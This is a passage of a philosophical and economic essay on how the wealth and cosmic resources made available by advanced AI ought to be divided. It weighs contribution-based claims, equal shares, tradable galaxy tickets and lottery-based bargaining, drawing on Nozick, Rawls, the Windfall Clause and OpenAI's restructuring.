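A company that wins the race to build advanced AI could argue that its staff and investors deserve more than an equal share of what the technology makes available, because the staff did the work and the investors put up the money. This argument rests on contribution rather than on what the company could take by force. In the example of A and B, a disagreement point of (60, 10) gives A 75 of the 100 units whether A became strong by inventing something or by stealing it, but someone who wants to reward contribution would treat those cases differently.

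People defend a larger share for builders on grounds of desert, entitlement and incentives, which support rewards of very different sizes. A builder might be owed a fixed amount that is huge by present standards, or a permanent fraction of all reachable resources. Even 1% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord estimates are reachable would be 200 million galaxies.

### Desert for effort and risk

The argument from desert is that people should get more if they work hard or risk their money and careers on a project that may fail. But effort and risk have limits. An engineer who works 80 hours a week does about twice as much as one who works 40, and an investor who puts in $10 million can lose only $10 million. A reward proportional to either would be a fortune at most. To claim a fraction of the universe, a builder has to appeal to the value of the result, which depends much more on luck, timing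 and other people's work.

Rawls's more basic objection was that nobody deserves to be born with a talent, such as one for mathematics, and that even the willingness to make an effort depends on family and circumstances that nobody earned. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick replied that a person can deserve a reward without deserving the abilities that earned it. A runner can deserve a medal, for example, without having done anything to deserve long legs. Nozick also thought that tracing all achievement to outside causes left too little of the autonomy that Rawls wanted to protect.

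This reply works best where the rules fix the prize in advance. Rawls could accept the runner's claim because he held that people are entitled to whatever a fair system of rules has led them to expect. But nobody has promised AI researchers a share of the universe. If they deserve something for their work, Nozick's reply does not settle whether it is a medal, a billion dollars or a tenth of the universe.

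### Entitlement through creation and exchange

In Nozick's own theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired from nature and to what others who were entitled to it freely gave or sold them, whether or not they deserve it. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends the season with $250,000. If the fans were entitled to their money, Nozick sees no injustice in the result, regardless of how hard Chamberlain found the games.

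There is no built-in limit to how much someone can be entitled to. If people already owned the galaxies, an AI company could sell them services in exchange for galaxies, and it might end up with a permanent fraction of the universe without wronging anyone. But no one owns the galaxies yet, and building an AI system does not create them, so someone would have to acquire them before anyone could trade them.

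John Locke thought that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick doubted that this settles how much they own. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars gains the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea gains the sea or just loses the juice. Similarly, landing a probe on one planet mixes no labour with the hundred billion other stars in its galaxy.

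Nozick kept a version of Locke's condition that taking something must not leave others worse off, and he applied it to inventions. A patent leaves others no worse off for as long as they would have lacked the invention without the inventor. Since someone else would probably have made it later, he suggested that patents should last about as long as independent discovery would have taken. If the leading AI labs are only months apart, a patent on advanced AI would last only months under this rule.

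### Incentives

The argument from incentives is that if investors expect no return, they won't fund the work, and everyone will be poorer. Rawls allowed inequalities that improve the position of the worst off. But the incentive argument supports only as much reward as the work requires, and a very distant reward hardly motivates anyone. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1 million payable in a century is worth $73 today. A galaxy that ships will reach in a million years would give an ordinary investor no incentive, although it might motivate a founder who doesn't discount the future and has linear values, meaning that twice the resources are twice as good.

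The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy outside farming kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. Innovation was rapid during this period, which suggests that builders don't need most of the value they create to keep innovating. However, Nordhaus did not measure how many more inventions a larger share would have produced. People who think builders deserve a larger share could also read his figure as evidence that innovators are badly underpaid. Applied to the reachable galaxies, even this small percentage would give builders 440 million of them.

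The philosopher G. A. Cohen questioned whether incentive payments are just even when they are necessary. He imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he will return the child only if the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. The argument may be sound, but the kidnapper makes its second premise true. Similarly, if researchers could work for less but refuse to, the public may have to pay what they ask without owing it to them as a matter of justice. The comparison is harsh, because researchers have every right to turn down a job, but it shows how an appeal to incentives can reflect bargaining power.

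### Measuring contribution

To reward contribution, someone has to measure it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in 1953. Imagine that the parties join a project one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the value that its arrival adds. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- It divides the whole value of the project.
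- It treats interchangeable parties alike.
- It gives nothing to a party that never adds anything.
- When two projects are combined, each party gets the sum of what it would get from them separately.

Suppose a lab, a chip maker and a data supplier are all indispensable to a project worth 1. The project is worth nothing until all three have joined, so the last to join gets all the credit. Each party is last in two of the six possible orders, so its average share is a third. The shares would be the same even if the lab had worked for ten years and the data supplier for an afternoon.

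Now suppose there are two interchangeable labs and one indispensable supplier. The project needs the supplier and either lab:

| Order of arrival | Lab 1 adds | Lab 2 adds | Supplier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1, Lab 2, supplier | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lab 2, Lab 1, supplier | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lab 1, supplier, Lab 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lab 2, supplier, Lab 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Supplier, Lab 1, Lab 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
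| Supplier, Lab 2, Lab 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

With n interchangeable labs, the supplier gets n/(n + 1) and each lab gets 1/(n(n + 1)). A lab with no rivals would get half, but the same lab doing the same work would get a thirtieth if it had four equally good rivals. Competition could even leave rival labs with nothing. The supplier and any one lab can produce everything without the others, so a deal that no coalition wants to leave gives the supplier everything.

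The Shapley value is an imperfect measure of desert. If the two labs merge, their combined share rises from a third to a half, although they contribute nothing new. A supplier might be indispensable only because a government refuses to license its competitors. In both cases, a party's Shapley value is higher because of scarcity, which is a source of bargaining power. Someone who uses the Shapley value to measure desert may therefore end up close to the view that shares should follow power.

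A lab whose rivals would soon have built advanced AI anyway mainly makes it arrive sooner. About three galaxies slip out of reach each year, so a lab that brought the technology forward by a year would add about three galaxies to the 20 billion within reach. People alive at the time would also gain a year of better medicine and other benefits. Three galaxies would be an extraordinary fortune, but they are a negligible fraction of the total. This estimate assumes that the transition to advanced AI would go equally well with or without the lab. If the lab's extra care raised the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, its expected contribution would be 1% of the total. By the same measure, a careless lab's contribution could be negative.

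### Other contributors, and people exposed to the risk

AI companies train their models on text, images and code by millions of people, most of whom were never asked. A company can do without almost any one of these authors, but not without all of them. Suppose a lab needs text from any 100,000 of a million equally useful authors, and nothing else. By Shapley's method, the authors together get about 10% of the value. If they formed a union that supplied all the text or none, they would be as indispensable as the lab and would get 50%. Their measured contribution therefore depends on whether they can organise. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a suit over pirated copies. The settlement compensated authors for past copying but gave them no stake in later profits.

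Earlier scientists and the taxpayers who funded many of them have claims too. The economist Herbert Simon attributed about 90% of income in rich countries to social capital, mainly shared knowledge and institutions. Nozick's followers can answer that scientists who publish freely have made a gift, and that a gift creates no debt. This answer is harder for a builder who relies on desert, because work given away is still a contribution. It also doesn't apply to taxpayers, who neither sold nor freely gave their support. A builder might reply that taxes on profits repay taxpayers, but this helps only people in countries that can tax the companies.

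Building advanced AI may also endanger people who have no part in it. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) object to a future in which a few companies collect the profits after humanity has borne the risks. If a project had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be about 80 million, nearly all of them people who never agreed to the risk. It would be strange to reward investors for risking their money while ignoring the risk to everyone else's lives. Builders would seem to owe compensation, at the least, before they could claim a reward.

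A lab might reply that a less careful rival would have built the same technology anyway. If so, the lab is less responsible for the danger, but it also deserves less credit for the benefits, because the rival would have produced most of those too. The lab could still claim credit for the difference its care made.

### The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted AI companies to promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity, and to do so before anyone knew who would win. Their suggested rates work like income tax brackets, with profits measured against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In their example, a company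 makes $5 trillion in profit in a year when the world produces $268 trillion, and it owes $488 billion, just under a tenth of that profit.

Such a promise is cheap while success is unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning that much by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They accept that taxation might be better overall, but a company can sign a pledge without waiting for a political majority, and the money can go to people in other countries.

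Companies might also have selfish reasons to sign a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) modelled companies under pressure to deploy AI before it is safe. In the model, companies often gained by joining the clause, joined more often when the competition was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals were. A company that had already won the race might be less cooperative.

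The clause's highest rate is 50%, so a company always keeps more than half of its profits. A company whose profits equalled half of gross world product would give away about 44% of those profits and keep 28% of gross world product. The clause therefore allows a company to keep a fraction of world output permanently.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set a fixed limit on investors' returns when it created a for-profit arm under its original nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) limited first-round investors to 100 times what they put in, and justified that multiple by the risks they faced. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and in 2021 chief executive Sam Altman said the multiple was in single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Investors accepted a lower maximum as investing in OpenAI became less risky, which is what the incentive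 argument would predict.

*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2020 that a successful company might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have it.

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace the caps on returns with ordinary stock. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. Competition limits what each company can earn, so a cap matters less. But it also makes each company easier to replace, which weakens its claim to an unlimited return. And the caps would have mattered most if one company had pulled ahead despite the competition.

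The company completed the change that October. Board chair Taylor (2025) explained in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and held equity worth about $130 billion, and would receive more if the company's value reached a certain level. Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion according to Fortune (2025), so the Foundation's stake was about 26%.

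Whether the nonprofit gained from the change depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but gets $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI pays out $100 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $99 trillion under the caps but gets $26 trillion from its stake. The two arrangements break even at about $1.35 trillion. The change gave the nonprofit more in ordinary futures but took away most of its share in extreme ones, where the resources of space would be at issue.

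### Open Global Investment and the offers of 2026

Another way to spread builders' returns is to let more people become owners. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop advanced AI under government regulation while selling shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Rival powers could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would commit not to seize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them.

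Bostrom compares this with a project owned by the United States government, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An American national project would have one of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the comparison assumes that ownership of AI shares would be distributed roughly as stock ownership is now.

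Under this proposal, returns would go to people who could afford to invest, whether or not they had helped to build anything. Bostrom defends it mainly as feasible, because property law already exists and powerful people who own shares have a reason to uphold it. That is closer to an argument from power than to an argument about what people deserve. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, so it doesn't by itself justify permanent shares of space, although strong protection for shareholders could make early holdings hard to undo.

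Bostrom also suggests that the exact division might matter little to most people. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. That would be ample for anyone with satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can fulfil almost completely. It would not be enough for people with linear values or for people who care about having more than others, and he acknowledges that many people do care about this.

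In 2026 AI companies began offering the public a stake. In April OpenAI published ideas including a public wealth fund, dividends for citizens and taxes on robots (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*). By July Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In October Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, while OpenAI explored ways to share profits (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*).

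Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger public stake in major AI companies, at 50%. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) criticises his proposal as a poor fit for the industry. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% supported making AI companies hand over half of their stock. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If so, the 5% may reflect the companies' bargaining position more than what they think they owe.

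None of these percentages measures the public's share of the total value. If Nordhaus's 2.2% held for AI, a fund with 5% of the shares would receive about 0.1% of the value created, but the public would get most of the rest through cheaper goods and services. If a single company took the resources of space for itself, the fund's 5% might be almost all that anyone else received, and an American fund would leave out most of the world.

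## The view that everyone should have an equal claim

People who believe in equal claims start from the fact that no one owns the galaxies yet, whereas AI companies that offer 5% of their shares treat the public's stake as a gift from the owners. They think anyone who wants more than an equal share has to justify it to the people who would get less. They would divide A and B's 100 units 50/50, even though A could secure 60 without an agreement.

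This is a form of justice as impartiality, so its defenders need to explain why A's 60 units should not count. John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and Brian Barry each gave a different explanation.

### Why A's fallback might not count

Rawls asked what principles people would choose in an "original position", an imaginary meeting at which nobody knows their own wealth, talents, beliefs or place in society. If they cannot agree, they go back to a world in which everyone pursues their own interests, so there is still a disagreement point. But nobody knows whether they would be A or B in that world, so nobody can use a good fallback to demand better terms. Rawls thought they could not reasonably expect more than an equal share and would be irrational to accept less, so they would begin from equality. They would then allow inequalities that improve the position of the worst off. If giving A more raised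 the total from 100 to 130 and left A with 75 and B with 55, they would prefer that to 50/50.

Ignorance alone doesn't lead to this result. John Harsanyi, who used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, assumed that each person has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility. If A and B both have linear values, every division of the 100 units has an expected utility of 50, so 100/0 is as good as 50/50. Rawls avoided this by making his parties extremely cautious, so that they judge each arrangement by its worst position. Such caution makes sense when the worst position is slavery or hunger, but is harder to defend when it is owning only one galaxy.

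In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), Scanlon let the people making the agreement know who they are. He held that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. He counted an agreement as forced if people accept it under threat, or only because they are in a weak bargaining position, for instance because others can hold out longer. This excludes both usual sources of bargaining power, a better fallback and greater patience.

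Scanlon's test compares the complaints that different people could make. Under a rule that lets bargaining power set shares, B gets 25 units and can ask why. A can reply that A would have taken 60 without a deal, which explains why A is holding out but gives B no reason to think the rule fair. Under an equal split, A can complain of getting 10 units less than the fallback. This complaint has no weight if A would have seized the 60 units from B, but it is stronger if A would have settled empty space that nobody else could reach. Critics say that the test's result therefore depends mostly on how "reasonably" is interpreted, and they have a point, because two people who disagree about A's complaint can both claim to be applying the test.

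In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), Barry chose Scanlon's test over Rawls's, so the disagreement point plays no part in his theory. He also argued that nobody can be certain enough about how people should live to justify imposing their view on those who reject it. Applied to space, this argument counts against letting any one religion or philosophy fill the universe, and in favour of letting people use their own shares as they see fit.

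### Resources that nobody made

Ignoring bargaining power does not by itself justify equal shares, because some people might have a better claim for another reason, such as having done the work. Galaxies are a good case for equal shares because most of these other reasons are weak. Nobody can claim galaxies as a product of their labour, and nobody has built a life around owning one, so dividing them equally takes nothing away from anyone. The number of galaxies also doesn't depend on how people share them, whereas sharing a harvest equally might discourage farmers from planting the next year.

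Thomas Paine made a similar argument about land in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He held that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone, while farmers owned the value they added. Landowners therefore owed the rest of the community a ground rent, which he wanted to use to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. On Paine's reasoning, an AI company could charge for its ships and software, but it would owe the rest of humanity rent for the stars it used.

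Equal shares don't have to be identical. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an uninhabited island by auctioning everything on it, with the same number of clamshells for each person to spend. They rerun the auction until nobody prefers someone else's purchases to their own. If space were divided this way, one person might spend a whole budget on a star close to home, and another might buy several remote galaxies. Neither could complain about what the other bought, because both started with the same purchasing power.

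Existing law settles little of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space and says that exploration should benefit all countries. It doesn't say how to divide the benefits, or whether equality would mean equal shares for countries or for people.

### One plan for everyone, or a share for each

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving everyone an equal say in what a superintelligent AI does, without dividing anything. People who hadn't helped build the AI would count as much as those who had. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where these improved wishes agree. One of his aims was to give people no reason to fight over what goals the AI is given.

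Unlike majority rule, Yudkowsky's proposal was meant to make it easier for a strongly opposed minority to block an action than for a majority to start one. That protects people from a plan they would hate, but it is less useful for dividing resources, where one person's gain is another's loss. If people's improved wishes still conflicted over who should get a galaxy, the AI would have no agreement to act on.

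The most detailed recent proposal, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), gives people separate shares. *AI 2040* is a recommended scenario, not a forecast, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its epilogue and a supplement, the Space Governance Plan, which the AI Futures Project labels speculative, deal with the resources of space. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team kept this material out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find talk of auctioning galaxies too strange.

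Everyone receives a tradable ticket, worth on average about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. That is two galaxies each, based on Ord's estimate that 20 billion are reachable. Owners can use their share as they like, subject to universal rules against things like slavery and torture.

The plan also sets aside 10% of the resources, or two billion galaxies, for people who behaved altruistically. This departs from equal shares, and it would be hard to administer because a reward that large would give everyone a reason to look altruistic. The reward might also do little to change behaviour, since people who fear permanent inequality are more likely to accumulate wealth than to be good and hope for a share.

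Another suggestion is to release the resources in stages, for example 10% at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. Waiting loses very little, since holding everything back for a thousand years would forfeit only about 3,000 galaxies. People could then correct mistakes made in the early rounds before most of the resources were gone. But someone would have to stop people from taking the unreleased part.

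The Space Governance Plan suggests putting a superintelligent guardian on every probe that leaves for another star, to stop the settlers from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea. If someone conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, so enforcement has to be local and has to prevent violations instead of punishing them. The guardian would have to remain stronger than everyone else in its star system and monitor any industry that could build weapons or ships. Forethought accepts that a bug shared by every guardian would be disastrous and that a bad set of rules could last forever. It would probably oppose the idea unless designers could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only a narrow code. Without some such system, someone with a ticket for two galaxies might keep only what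 they could defend.

In the comments on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one person was dismayed that so few people now consider Yudkowsky's approach as an alternative. Another liked the approach but thought that a treaty needs terms a fairly smart reader can see are fair after one paragraph, and knew of no such paragraph for extrapolated volition. Separate shares do have this advantage, since people can check whether they received two galaxies far more easily than they can check what they would have wanted after a thousand years of thought.

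### Whether people should be able to sell their shares

In July 2026 a critic of the plan objected that tradable tickets would turn today's wealth into permanent ownership of the universe. The tickets start out equal, but the rich can offer assets on Earth in exchange for them. The epilogue itself describes some people buying up others' galaxies. The critic would still consider this future lucky, since even its poorest people would be rich by today's standards, but finds the inequality unacceptable.

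The critic's main argument is that owning more could mean living longer. People soon run out of uses for a bigger house, but a mind that runs on computers needs energy for every year it exists, so an owner of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as an owner of one. Russia's privatization in the 1990s is also a discouraging precedent for equal claims. Citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, but many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the industry.

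The price would determine how far trade concentrates ownership. The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion today. If the reachable galaxies were worth the same in total, each would cost $25,000, and buying out even a billion people would take $50 trillion. For this reason, a commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that more than a small minority would be able to sell. But if most people placed little value on places they would never see, the price per galaxy might fall to $250. Buyers could then buy the tickets of nine billion people for $4.5 trillion, less than 1% of the world's assets.

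The comparison with Russia is also imperfect. Many Russians sold because they needed the money. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million per person per year by 2035. With that income, few people would have to sell a galaxy to pay for food, but they might still sell because they had not thought about what they would want in a million years.

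*Dos Capital*, a commentary on wealth after AI, lists other conditions for inequality to grow without limit. Returns on capital must stay high, machines must replace all labour, governments must not redistribute much, and people must respect private property at any scale. The last condition is far from certain, as *On Owning Galaxies* argues. But if people don't respect property at that scale, the original equal shares are no safer than shares bought later.

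The critic's preferred remedy is to make the shares inalienable. Owners could not sell them, borrow against them or grant thousand-year leases on them. American law already treats some assets this way, including Social Security benefits and human organs. But the ban would block trades that both sides want. Someone who cares only about life on Earth would have to keep two galaxies and go without whatever a buyer would have paid.

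The critic replies that nearly everyone would find some use for a share, such as mining it and sending the output home. That works for nearby stars, but if settlers spread at close to the speed of light, most galaxies will be too far away to send anything back. An owner on Earth could only decide what happens there. A ban on selling such a galaxy would also be hard to enforce, because the owner could keep the title but agree to fill the galaxy with whatever a buyer wants in return for a house on Earth.

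A smaller inalienable share would avoid much of this drawback. If each of ten billion people had to keep a million stars and could sell the rest, the protected holdings would take up at most 0.001% of the reachable stars, by Ord's figures. Everyone would have an enormous reserve that they could not lose through a bad decision. This arrangement would not satisfy people who object to inequality itself, because the richest could still live far longer than everyone else.

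The other remedy is to leave most of the resources unallocated. The critic would distribute everything within 1,000 light years now and assign each further 1,000-light-year shell through some later competition or civic process. The first shell contains perhaps ten million stars, about one for every thousand people, so nearly everything would remain unallocated. Later rounds could also include people who lost out in earlier ones.

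However, if each later round gives equal shares to everyone alive, people could gain influence over the division by adding to the population. Someone could make a million copies of themselves and collect a million shares, so the critic suggests counting all copies as one person. Someone could also raise a million children to share their goals. The critic answers that forcing one's goals on children could count as violating the plan's universal rights, but a ban would be hard to enforce against parents who did it secretly. A competition has a different weakness, because the winners of the first round could use their winnings to win the next.

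*Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends a third option, allowing trade and redistributing afterwards. It argues that markets will still allocate goods efficiently in the far future, and that democracies can still commit to peaceful redistribution. Redistribution may also become more popular once people can no longer say that wealth rewards hard work. But this approach relies on democratic institutions surviving while a few people buy most of the resources, and large owners could use their wealth to prevent redistribution. Inalienable shares and staged release avoid relying on that.

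### Owning capital and controlling it

Similar choices arise well before anyone reaches another galaxy. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways to share the income from machines after AI has replaced most human labour. They set aside how much money each scheme would distribute and ask how much control over the machines it would give to citizens:

| Arrangement | What citizens control |
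|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, since they rely on the owners |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for a government that taxes and regulates the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes for a government that also owns shares |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, with dividends and usually votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines that they can shut down themselves |

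The ranking is only approximate, since a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than they would have as millions of small shareholders who never coordinate. But the difference between taxing a company and owning part of it would matter in space, because a government can tax only the activities within its reach, while a shareholder is owed dividends wherever the company operates.

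Tickets for galaxies are a form of universal basic capital. They would give people more legal control than a dividend from somebody else's galaxies would. But whoever directs the AI systems in a galaxy would control it in practice, so an owner would need something like a kill switch to be secure.

Trammell and Ho also ask why a government should hand out capital when it could hand out cash and let people buy capital themselves. People might save too little, and a government might manage investments more cheaply than they could. Trade in capital could also endanger third parties, since someone who could build an army of self-copying drones would threaten everyone, including people who had never sold that person anything. This danger is the strongest reason to restrict trade in galaxies, because a seller has no reason to consider the harm to others. But it supports a limit on how much anyone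 can own more directly than it supports a ban on selling.

### Whether the powerful would comply

An equal split gives A 10 units less than A could secure alone, so a self-interested A would refuse it. Barry thought that people also want to act in ways they can justify to others. Many people do, but a government or an AI system might not, and those could be the most powerful parties. A self-interested party can have reason to accept equality before anyone knows who will be strong, but A already knows that it is the stronger party.

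Welfare states offer some evidence about how the strong treat people they don't need. Trammell and Ho describe a pessimistic argument that democracy and welfare spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed skilled workers, who could strike. If machines do all the work, workers would lose that power. They think this argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country supports large groups whose labour has little market value, such as disabled, destitute and elderly people. Each taxpayer keeps paying because the others support a legal system that punishes anyone who stops.

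Pensions are weak evidence that powerful people will support those with little power, since elderly people vote in large numbers and own a lot of property. Support for the destitute is better evidence, but it is usually a small fraction of the average income. This record suggests that powerful people will often pay for a minimum, but it gives much less reason to expect them to accept equal shares.

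### Bad uses and unequal welfare

Some people object that an equal division would give much of the universe to fanatics. In the comments on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one person doubted that rules against slavery and torture would prevent the loss of most of the possible value. A defender of the plan replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle over whose ideas win, and that mutual tolerance had worked better than religious war. The defender also expected dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few thousand years. Another participant was less sure, because believers could tell an AI system to keep them faithful forever, and others might do the same to prove their loyalty. Nobody has good evidence about how often that would happen.

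Equal shares could lose much of the future's potential value if good uses are rare. Suppose 1% of people would use their resources 100 times as well as everyone else. An equal division would then achieve only about 2% of the value of giving that 1% everything. But this supports giving resources to people with good values, which dividing by power doesn't do unless the powerful have better values than most. Trade might help, because the 1% could buy galaxies from people who don't much care about them. Inalienable shares would rule this out, so people who worry about wasted resources have a reason to prefer tradable ones.

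Equal resources also don't make people equally well off. In the lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a disabled person may need more income than others to do the same things. In the example with the curved edge, an equal split of the resources gives A a utility of 0.5 and B 0.71. Equalizing utility would mean reducing B's share to 38.2%, and maximizing total utility would mean reducing it to 25%. All three divisions are impartial in some sense, so impartiality doesn't settle which is right.

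Sen's example matters less when everyone owns a galaxy, because anyone could get whatever treatment or equipment exists. People would then differ mostly in what they want. Dworkin thought that people should take responsibility for their own tastes, so someone who acquires a taste for champagne has no claim to a larger income. On that view A and B should each get half, even if A wants more. Someone who cares about welfare itself would need a common scale for comparing A's satisfaction with B's, and finding one is also a problem for the egalitarian solution.

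## The view that a lottery should set the disagreement point

Under this proposal, the parties still bargain, but they measure their gains from the random-dictator point, which is what each would expect if a fair lottery picked one of them to decide everything. The lottery need not be held, and it gives everyone an equal claim without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

If A and B value every unit equally, a fair draw gives each an even chance of all 100 units, which is worth 50. The disagreement point moves from (60, 10) to (50, 50), which leaves no surplus to divide, so the result is an equal split. The draw makes more difference when the parties want different things, because they can then usually find a deal that both prefer to the draw.

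### The curved example with a draw

In the example with the curved edge, A's utility equals its share of the resources, x, and B's utility is the square root of the rest. Whoever wins the draw gets a utility of 1 and the loser gets 0, so the disagreement point is (½, ½). The Nash solution now maximises

(x − ½) × (√(1 − x) − ½)

which peaks at x = 0.631. B gets 36.9% of the resources, up from 33.3% when disagreement would leave both with nothing.

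B would accept as little as 25% of the resources for certain instead of the draw, because the square root of a quarter is a half. A would need 50%. Together they need only 75% to be as well off as with the draw, so avoiding it leaves 25% for them to divide. The Nash solution gives 13.1 of those 25 percentage points to A and 11.9 to B.

The choice of bargaining rule also matters less when the draw is the starting point. B gets 37.0% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and 38.2% under the egalitarian one. Doubling B's utility numbers previously cut B's egalitarian share to 17.2%, but now cuts it only to 33.8%, and no change of scale could push it below 25%. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, derive a rule of this kind from five familiar axioms. It gives each of n parties 1/n of the most it could get, then divides whatever remains equally.

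### Bargaining between moral theories

Much of the thinking about this starting point concerns a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties that bargain over what the person should do. They use the weighted Nash solution and weight each theory by the person's credence in it, which is how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Under the random-dictator point, the person's credence in a theory is also that theory's chance of winning the draw.

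Moral theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore look for a disagreement point that leads to sensible choices. Besides the lottery, they consider the "anti-utopia" point, where each theory gets the worst available outcome by its own standards, and a point fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. They don't settle on any of these.

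One of their examples shows what can go wrong with the anti-utopia point. A grant-maker has four applications and is torn between a theory on which all sentient animals matter and one on which only humans do:

| Application | All animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
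| Injecting rats for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Neither theory favours the rat experiments, so their presence on the list shouldn't affect the decision. Without them, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0), and with equal credences the Nash solution is to fund the disease project. Adding them moves the point to (−50, 0) and changes the Nash solution to cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest preventing this by counting only efficient options when identifying the worst outcome. The random-dictator point avoids the problem because neither theory ranks the rat experiments first, so it is (15, 5) with or without them.

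Doing nothing has a different weakness as the disagreement point for dividing space. If one party wanted the universe to stay empty, doing nothing would already be its favourite outcome, so nobody could offer it anything better. A lottery gives that party only a chance of getting its way, which leaves room for a deal.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, arrive at a similar lottery through voting. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If negotiations fail and all the delegates vote for their favourites, the result is a random-dictator lottery. This voting rule gives the delegates of a theory with 51% of the seats a reason to bargain with the others, whom they could ignore under ordinary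 majority voting.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than the simpler method of averaging each option's scores across theories, weighted by credence. One of their reasons is that the Nash solution treats splitting a charity budget and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it as equivalent, as long as every theory expects the same from both. Most people who want to split a budget would like the coin toss less. Similarly, if A and B have linear values, splitting the universe equally and actually drawing lots for all of it are equally good for both, so anyone who finds the draw appalling must care about something other than the two parties' expected utility.

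### A later defence, and a rival starting point

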